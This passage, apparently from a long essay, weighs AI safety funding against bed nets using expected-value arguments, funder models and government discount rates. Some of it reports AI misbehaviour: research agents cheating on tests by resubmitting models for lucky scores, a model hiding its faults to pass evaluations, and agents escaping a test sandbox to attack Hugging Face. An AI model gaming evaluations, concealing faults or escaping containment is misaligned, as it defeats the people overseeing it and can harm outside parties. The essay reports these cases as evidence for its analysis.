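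These results are good evidence that researchers can reduce faults they already know how to test for, but the improvement is often partial. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts but warn that an AI agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might manipulate the tests.

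Several unmeasured steps separate a better test score from a lower risk of extinction. Suppose a method removes 30% of a model's measured deception. Suppose also that:

- a tenth of possible AI catastrophes would come from deception of that kind
- a tenth of the improvement would survive in the far more capable systems that could cause one
- half of developers would adopt the method
- there is a one-in-five chance that nobody would otherwise have found it in time.

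Multiplying these five figures gives a 0.03% cut in the risk from AI, or a cut of three in 10 million if that risk is 0.1%. Only the first figure resembles anything in the experiment. If each of the other four could be three times too high or too low, the result could be up to 81 times too high or too low.

The faults that matter most may also be the hardest to test for. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when a system works on its own for days. They didn't check whether their improvements would last through further training on other tasks. If the research had succeeded, a funder would hope to see the model behave well in every test, but a model able to hide its faults could get the same scores.

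### What the next dollar buys

The same experiment shows how far the price of one kind of research can fall. At about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents running for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips. For $100 million, a funder could buy 100,000 such runs, but nobody has a list of 100,000 well-understood faults to fix. The money would soon have to go to problems that are harder to define and check, and the agents' record is weak evidence of how well they would do on those.

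Greaves and MacAskill expect returns to diminish fairly strongly, and they aren't sure their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best projects for the long term. 80,000 Hours suggests that returns are logarithmic. If so, and if the example grant lowers the risk by one in a million when the field spends $1 billion, the same grant would lower it by about one in five million when the field spends $5 billion.

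That calculation assumes the available projects stay the same, which is doubtful in a field changing this quickly. Coefficient Giving believes that advances in AI raised the returns to technical safety research, and says it was slow to act on this. More capable models give researchers better subjects to study and better research tools. Coefficient Giving also thinks the field remains underfunded relative to the risks. As the field's largest funder, it knows the available projects well, but it is judging its own programme. Even if the field is underfunded overall, there may not be enough good projects to spend a particular $100 million on this year.

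### How safety funding could backfire

Safety funding might also raise the risk. A model that reliably follows instructions is a better product, so alignment research can bring AI companies more revenue to spend on faster development. If a grant funds work that a company would have paid for anyway, the company can spend its own money on something else. Agents that can improve a model's safety scores could perhaps be used to improve its capabilities instead.

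An attempt to measure a danger can itself do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored. No philanthropic grant caused the attack.

A slightly earlier launch can cancel a grant's benefit. Suppose, as in one of Bostrom's models, that the risk from AI falls by a tenth for each year of research before launch. The example grant removes a thousandth of that risk, about as much as three and a half days of research would. If the grant also brought the launch forward by three and a half days, it would not reduce risk overall, whether the initial risk is 0.1% or 10%. Policy work that gave researchers three and a half more days before launch would reduce risk as much as the grant.

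Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is reasonable for most projects, but the net effect could still be much smaller than intended. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by five in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected fall is one in a million, compared with the three in a million a funder would estimate by counting only the successes.

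### When AI safety loses to nets

The next table shows how much these uncertainties affect the expected number of lives saved, or made possible, by each $100 of safety spending. For comparison, $100 spent on nets saves about 0.02 lives. The middle column of results uses the 50 billion lives that humanity can expect if it faces a 20% risk of extinction every century.

| Risk from AI | Share of it that $1 billion removes | 100 trillion future lives | 50 billion future lives | People alive now only |
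|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 1 | 0.0005 | Under 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.8 |

The first row is Greaves and MacAskill's own unfavourable case, which they call unreasonable. It puts the cost of AI safety at $100,000 per life. With such a long future, nets are the better choice only if we are pessimistic about both the risk and the research, whereas with either of the shorter futures, pessimism about one of them is enough.

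Few people who have studied AI risk would put it as low as 0.001%, though some public estimates are below 0.01%. The other figure is easier to defend than it looks, because a programme that could either remove 1% of the risk or add 1% to it would remove 0.001% on average if its chance of helping were 50.05%. But it would be a coincidence for the chances of helping and harming to be so nearly even, and anyone who doubts that the programme helps has just as much reason to fear that it does harm.

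### When the probabilities are only guesses

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this thin, a funder should take an imprecise approach, keeping a whole set of probabilities that fit the evidence instead of settling on one. One grant is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every member of the set. Suppose the set runs from a 0.1% risk to a 10% risk, and $1 billion removes between 0.001% and 1% of that risk. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, each $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected 0.1 to 10,000 lives, so it does better than nets across the whole range. If only people alive now count, the range runs from far below the figure for nets to far above it, so neither choice is better.

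Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set would include their unfavourable case, though they are more confident that the case would be unreasonable as a single best guess. Their reply deals with small benefits, but it does less to answer a funder whose set includes the possibility that the programme slightly raises the risk. A longer future can make up for a benefit being small, but it magnifies a harm by just as much. So if the funder can't rule out that the programme does harm on balance, the imprecise approach gives no verdict, however many future lives are at stake.

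The more general worry, called cluelessness, is that people can't tell which of their choices would make the distant future better. Almost any act has enormous unplanned effects, if only because it changes who will be born. Greaves and MacAskill argue that for trivial choices these effects cancel out in expectation, since nobody has any reason to think they favour one option over another. A safety programme is different because people can reason about its intended effect.

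People can reason badly, though. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity by force, having never thought of the benefits of science. Modern funders may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that funders can allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, and that decisions have to rest on what people know at the time. This defends the funders' rationality, but the medieval person could have given the same defence. The example is a reason to fund work that would reveal mistakes early and to be wary of projects that would be hard to reverse.

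Cluelessness doesn't clearly favour nets either, because saving 20,000 children also changes the distant future in ways nobody can trace. The usual figures for nets leave those effects out. A funder who ignores the distant effects of one grant has to ignore those of the other too.

### Preferring known odds

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, even when they have no reason to expect a worse result from the unknown ones. Asked to bet on the colour of a ball, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they bet on. This ambiguity aversion seems to favour nets, because the evidence on them is much better.

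Greaves and MacAskill argue that this depends on what the funder wants to be sure about. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and someone offers you a second $100 bet, on black, from either urn. If you choose the unknown urn, you will win exactly $100 whatever the mixture. The bet with unknown odds removes your uncertainty because it offsets a risk you already had.

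Safety work can be like the second bet. Suppose the risk from AI is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, a programme would remove 1% of it, and two funders both judge by the worst case. The funder who cares about how the world turns out assumes a 10% risk, and so estimates that the programme lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The funder who cares about personally making a difference assumes a 0.1% risk, and so estimates a reduction one hundredth as large. Greaves and MacAskill think the first attitude suits an altruist better, and it seems odd to value a safety programme less because the danger might be small when it might also be very large. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, which other philosophers dispute.

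Their argument works best for programmes that can't do harm. A programme that might speed up AI development could do the most harm in the world where the risk is already highest, which would give a cautious funder a reason to avoid it on either version.

### Tiny chances of vast value

The example grant has only a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference. Greaves and MacAskill regard objections to relying on such small chances as one of the most plausible ways their case could fail. They compare saving 1,000 people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the 1,000 die. It seems at least permissible to save the 1,000. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always requires such a gamble when the prize is large enough.

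The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 that avoiding fanaticism is hard, as Greaves and MacAskill describe. Like Wilkinson, they use a sequence of gambles, each slightly less likely to succeed than the last but with a much larger prize. Suppose the sequence starts with saving 1,000 lives for certain, and each step cuts the previous probability by 1% and multiplies the lives by ten. After about 2,750 steps, the probability is one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the certain 1,000 lives to the final gamble must either reject one of the steps, however much the prize grows, or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting a step timidity. They show that timidity leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes the value of a choice depend on distant events that the choice can't affect.

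If funders ignored any probability below some threshold, such as one in 100,000, then 1,000 donors who could each lower the risk by one in a million would all do nothing, although together they could lower it by one in 1,000. The threshold would also give strange results for probabilities close to it. A funder would count a chance slightly above it of saving ten people but ignore a chance slightly below it of saving everyone.

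Such a rule may not exclude the example grant. If the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1%, the grant lowers it from 1,000 in a million to 999 in a million, and both figures are well above the threshold. Only the one-in-a-million chance that the grant prevents extinction is tiny. The rule would therefore reduce the grant's value to zero only if it applied to the chance that the grant makes a difference, rather than to the chance of extinction itself.

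The first rule would instead lower some estimates of the future population. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate can be derived from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system, which the rule would exclude. Their restricted estimate would remain, and on that estimate the grant still does far more good than bed nets.

For a whole society, the probabilities involved in AI safety aren't tiny. Even on cautious figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. People take precautions against much smaller risks without being thought fanatical, such as wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of dying is one in a million. The example grant also has about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome. If the risk from AI is really 10%, and the grant removes the same share of it, that chance rises to one in 10,000.

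On the cautious figures, a $10,000 gift lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, which is less than the benefit of wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, about one in a billion. If the risk is 10%, the gift lowers it by one in 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill grant that the worry about fanaticism has more force for an individual donor, but they think intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable and would trust the verdict for society. That seems right for a donor whose gift adds to a programme that others are also funding. If it is worth spending $1 billion on the programme, it would be strange for each $10,000 of that to be a mistake. A donor who rejects fanaticism has a stronger objection when no such programme exists and the only argument for a project is that its success would be so valuable.

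## How funders and governments set their budgets

Few funders apply one moral view to their whole budget. Large philanthropies often divide their money between moral views before comparing grants, while governments apply standard rules written mainly for roads, hospitals and regulations. These procedures can affect how much weight a catastrophe gets as much as anyone's opinions about future people do.

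### Dividing the money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving funds both bed nets and alignment research without ranking them on one scale. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. One focuses on measurable gains in wellbeing, often for some of the world's poorest people. Another focuses on preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential. A third centres on scientific and technological progress, and the fourth on animal welfare.

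Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall. It has no formula for setting the shares, and said when it first explained the approach in 2016 that they need not be equal. The weight on catastrophe is set by the share for catastrophic risks, and concern for the poor is reflected in the share for global health. Once the catastrophic-risk share is fixed, an alignment grant competes with other ways of preventing catastrophes, and nobody has to show that it does more good than bed nets. None of the four worldviews treats equality as valuable in itself.

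The main argument for splitting a budget is that some moral views have no common unit. Someone who cares about the long-term future and someone who cares about people alive today may disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. Coefficient Giving admits that this position is controversial, and that following it means failing to do the most good by any single standard. It also considers the objection that a philanthropist should perhaps back its best guess. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist whose grants fail hasn't gone bankrupt in any comparable sense.

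A second argument for splitting a budget between worldviews is that returns diminish, so a funder that backs only one will eventually be paying for its weaker projects. This works well when the worldviews offer roughly similar value. But if every future life counts, AI safety does 5,000 times as much good as bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, and diminishing returns do little to justify buying nets. The case for splitting money between these two causes therefore depends almost entirely on refusing to compare them on a common scale.

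The share of funding each worldview receives can still change with the opportunities available. In an earlier account of its thinking, Open Philanthropy considered modelling worldviews as agents that make deals, so that more capital goes to a worldview when it has outstanding projects by its own standards. A breakthrough in alignment research could then attract more money even if nobody changed their views on future generations.

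Coefficient Giving chooses fields such as AI safety by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. When it chooses grants, it is willing to fund many projects that fail in order to find a few that succeed on a large scale. This is close to maximising expected value within a worldview, and it leaves little room for risk aversion that would favour a safe, modest project over a long shot.

### Two views and one budget

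Suppose a donor has $100 million and 50% credence in each of two views: that only people alive now count, and that every future life counts equally and the restricted estimate of 100 trillion lives is correct. For simplicity, suppose also that each programme does good in proportion to its funding.

| Budget | Lives if only living people count | Lives if all future people count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
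| All to nets | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Half to each | 14,100 | 50 million | 25 million |
| All to AI safety | 8,200 | 100 million | 50 million |

Averaging the two columns favours giving everything to AI safety. Splitting the budget in proportion to the donor's credence in each view gives $50 million each to AI safety and bed nets.

The two methods differ even more when the donor has little credence in the second view. Averaging sends the whole budget to AI safety if that credence is above about one in 8,500. At that credence, splitting the budget in proportion to credence would give AI safety only about $12,000.

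Averaging also requires the donor to decide how to compare the views. The table assumes that saving one living person is worth the same under both. If the donor instead scores the best budget under each view as 1 and the worst as 0, the extra lives in the second column no longer affect the result. Nets and AI safety then tie at 50% credence, and if the donor finds one view even slightly more credible, the whole budget goes to the cause that ranks highest under that view.

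Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, can give yet another split. It picks the budget that maximises the product of the two views' gains compared with having no agreement. If nothing would be spent without an agreement, AI safety gets about $85 million, because it has some value even on the view that counts only living people, while nets have almost none on the other view. But if half the budget would otherwise go to each view's preferred cause, any change would be worse on one of the views, so AI safety and nets still get $50 million each.

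### The moral parliament

Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool to make such choices visible. Users fill an imaginary parliament with delegates for different worldviews, in proportion to their credence in each, and choose how to combine the delegates' judgements. The tool then divides a budget among some of its 19 hypothetical projects.

Each worldview in the tool has settings for attitude to risk, which creatures matter, whether future people count, and whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits. Another setting controls how much justice and equity matter compared with pleasure or flourishing, so equality can count directly. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives weight to justice and equity but none to pleasure, and is very risk-averse.

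Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism community, drawing on a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents were utilitarians. When the model followed only the most popular worldview, the money went to preventing global catastrophes. Averaging across worldviews divided it between AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and bargaining spread the money across many causes.

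The facts about a project also matter, but more under some methods than others. One of the hypothetical projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats. When Rethink Priorities made the fund's success ten times as valuable, averaging and bargaining both favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. An estimate of how many people will ever live can therefore determine one donor's budget and hardly affect another's if they use different methods, even if they have the same moral uncertainty.

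### A model that allocates real money

Rethink Priorities also runs a fund that follows this kind of model. Nenadov Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund's first round distributed more than $700,000 across global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the model divides an assumed budget of $200 million among funds. Researchers first simulate each fund's results in natural units, such as years of life saved or years of chicken suffering averted. They then convert those results into a single score for each worldview, using that worldview's moral weights and attitude to risk. The model allocates the money in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as the fund receives more. It repeats this under six methods for combining worldviews and averages the six budgets, giving more weight to the methods the researchers find more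 credible.

Two settings mainly determine the weight on existential catastrophe. The model counts years of life saved separately from years "enabled", meaning those lived by people born later, so enabled years could have no value under a person-affecting worldview. Each worldview also has its own weights for effects in six periods, the last of which starts 500 years from now.

That last setting strongly affects the results. In the discussion of the fund's launch announcement (Rethink Priorities, 2026), researcher Laura Duffy explained that any meaningful weight on the period after 500 years gives catastrophic risk projects enormous scores. Five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 30%, ignore everything after the first century, which keeps those scores from determining the whole budget. The model also assumes a time of perils, so Thorstad's doubts about that idea apply to its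 far-future figures.

Attitudes to risk can remove much of a safety grant's remaining estimated value. One risk profile counts results in full up to the 97.5th percentile of the simulations and gives less and less weight to more extreme results. The example grant would prevent extinction in about one of a million simulations, so all its benefit would be among the results that this profile marks down. Other profiles penalise the chance of doing harm. A funder with a very cautious worldview that gives even 1% weight to the distant future may reject a safety project that could backfire, because the harm would be permanent.

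Rethink Priorities found that an earlier version of the model gave unstable estimates when it allowed for a long future. Even with 150,000 simulations, the average value of work on existential risk moved between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilised only after billions of simulations. The result depended almost entirely on how long humanity's descendants would last and how fast they would spread through space. The default cut-off at the year 3023 avoided this problem.

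Concern about AI has limited influence on the current budget. At launch, the model cut the value of other causes by 40% to allow for the chance that AI would make their work useless. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities said he chose the figure after informally asking several people, and that raising it to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety. Diminishing returns and risk-averse worldviews still limit what AI safety receives, and the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

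According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, views about animals, risk and whether anyone can predict distant effects matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. Rethink Priorities was still preparing a detailed analysis of how the budget changes with each assumption. Its *Cross-Cause Fund* page warns that the division between AI, biological and nuclear risk is less certain than the rest. One commenter on the launch worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Davis disputed this and asked critics to identify which inputs they thought were wrong. Anyone can do so because the assumptions are public.

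The model measures income gains in doublings. Doubling an income of $500 for a year counts as much as doubling an income of $50,000, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for the poorer person. The model does not add the extra weight that a prioritarian would give to benefits for people who are worse off.

### A price for reducing existential risk

Funders who have already decided to work on existential risk need a way to reject poor projects. They can set a maximum price for lowering the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The example grant lowers the risk by a hundredth of a basis point for $100 million, so it costs $10 billion per basis point.

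*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews ten ways to judge projects against a funding bar. The work was done some years earlier, and its figures are rough personal estimates. Randomised trials are not feasible, but a funder could compare people who narrowly got into a training fellowship with those who narrowly missed. The review recommends estimating intermediate results, such as research papers or policy contacts, and using clear thresholds to identify very good and very bad projects. It warns against scoring rubrics because a project with twice the score may not be twice as valuable.

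The proposed bars differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions.

| Bar | Price per basis point | Does the example grant pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend all the field's money to remove all the risk | $5.4 million | No |
| Match technical AI safety research | $27 million | No |
| Match the largest effort humanity could make | $3 billion | No |
| Match nets, counting only people alive now | $4.1 billion | No |
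| Open Philanthropy's estimate for beating global development work | $20 billion | Yes |

The second and third prices are medians, and the fourth uses this comparison's round figure of $5,000 per life. NunoSempere took the last price from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who gave it as $200 trillion per world saved. At $5,000 per life, that sum would save 40 billion lives, about five times the current world population. This price gives extinction much more weight than counting only people alive today would, but far less than the restricted estimate does.

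A funder choosing between causes needs to know how much good preventing extinction would do, which depends heavily on moral views about future people. To choose between two projects that both reduce extinction risk, it only needs to know which reduces the risk more per dollar, because the value of preventing extinction is the same for both. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. Someone who gets thousands of dollars' worth of benefit from a good pair should still buy the excellent pair that costs under $500. Confusing the two questions leads funders to pay too much for weak projects.

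For a longtermist, the example grant could therefore be far better than nets and still be a poor use of money set aside for existential risk. But the bars depend on how large the risk is. The first is based on a total existential risk of between 7% and 30%, and the third on lowering the risk from 100% to zero. If the total risk were only 0.1%, the figure used for AI alone in the example grant, the field's $3 billion to $15 billion would have to remove only ten basis points. The first bar would rise to between $300 million and $1.5 billion, which the grant would still fail to meet, while the third would rise to about $3 trillion, which it would easily meet.

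The bar for technical research has a different weakness. It assumes that the AI safety community has so far removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk, and it bases the cost on how many people have worked in the field and for how long. The median result is $27 million per basis point, but the average is $94 billion, because the cost per basis point is extremely high in a few simulations where the research achieves almost nothing. Averaging the risk removed per dollar instead gives about $7 million per basis point, which is the right figure for expected value. A funder who used the $94 billion average as the bar would accept projects thousands of times worse than that.

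These bars give no extra weight to the worse off or to equality. They also treat all reductions in extinction risk alike, so a funder would need a separate measure to assess a project that prevents a lasting tyranny.

### Government appraisal

In the United States, Circular A-4 sets out how federal agencies should assess major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies report results at discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, and describe effects on different income groups without weighting them.

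In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the 2003 guidance with a version that set a single discount rate of 2%, falling for effects in the more distant future. The new version also let agencies give more weight to gains and losses for people with low incomes and, in some cases, allow for risk aversion. With the recommended income-weighting exponent of 1.4, an extra dollar for someone on half the median income counts about 2.6 times (2¹·⁴) as much as a dollar for someone on the median. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the new version and restore the 2003 one.

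The British government's equivalent is the Treasury's Green Book. In the 2022 edition, the standard discount rate is 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for economic growth. Analysts leave out the growth part for risks to life and health, which leaves 1.5%. Both rates fall after 30 years. The Green Book also lets analysts weight gains by income, with an exponent of 1.3 instead of 1.4, so a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median income.

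Shulman and Thornley's programme against global catastrophes shows how much the rates matter. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost less than $400 billion and save American lives worth $1.27 trillion.

| Guidance and rate | Value today if the benefit comes in 10 years | Weight on a life saved in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 version, 7% | $646 billion | 0.1% |
| United States, 2003 version, 3% | $945 billion | 5% |
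| United States, 2023 version, 2% | $1.04 trillion | About 14% |
| Green Book rate for lives, 1.5% | $1.09 trillion | About 25% |

The programme passes at every discount rate because the danger is near-term. Protection against a catastrophe a century from now would be worth much less, especially at 7%. If the AI transition comes soon, a government's decision depends more on how much the programme reduces the risk than on which discount rate it chooses.

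The Green Book's discount rate includes 1% a year for catastrophic risk, which implies a 63% chance of a catastrophe within a century, compared with about 10% on Stern's assumption. This allowance covers upheavals that would only make a project worthless as well as extinction, so it isn't an estimate of extinction risk. It stays the same even when the policy under review would make catastrophe less likely. Analysts have to count that reduction as a separate benefit, which they then discount like everything else.

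Neither government gives extra weight to a disaster because it would kill everyone at once. Both normally value every resident's life equally, so income weights matter more for who pays for an AI safety programme than for how its benefits compare. Domestic appraisals also focus on residents, which leaves out the Congolese child sleeping under a bed net and most of the people the example grant protects.

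### What the funding totals show

There is no agreed total for AI safety funding. The available figures cover different years, and some count money that nobody has yet spent.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $50 million | Work to reduce catastrophic AI risk in 2020, in the estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite |
| About £27 million | The British government's alignment fund in February 2026, a programme whose partners include OpenAI and Microsoft |
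| $160 million | Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution |
| $3 billion to $15 billion | Wealth that might go to reducing all existential risks, in NunoSempere's older estimate |
| More than $4 billion | Everything Coefficient Giving has distributed, for all causes |

The last figure comes from the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Adding the rows would mix annual spending with savings and count some money twice. A total would also need a rule for counting research that serves several purposes, such as tests of whether AI systems can help people make pathogens.

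Company spending on AI safety is the hardest to define because some alignment work also makes products easier to sell. Companies could account for most of the field's funding or only a small part of it, depending on whether that work counts, and they seldom publish a separate safety budget.

A funder's budget is also weak evidence of its moral weights. Suppose a funder has logarithmic returns in both causes and spends until the last dollar does equal good in each. If it gives $160 million to AI safety and $212 million to nets, then at equal spending it must value a dollar for AI safety about three-quarters as much as a dollar for nets. That ratio depends on both how bad the funder thinks extinction is and how much it thinks its grants reduce the risk, so a funder that thought extinction ten times as bad, but its grants a tenth as effective, would choose the same budget. Coefficient Giving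 doesn't aim to equalise returns across worldviews, so its two grants are even weaker evidence of its moral weights.

Coefficient Giving's spending of $212 million on nets still rules out one explanation, that it maximises the expected total of all future lives on the restricted estimate. If it did, it would have no reason to buy nets. Governments also spend far less on AI safety than the 1% of national income that Jones recommends for the United States. They may reject his estimate of the risk, doubt that the money would reduce it, or never have made the calculation.
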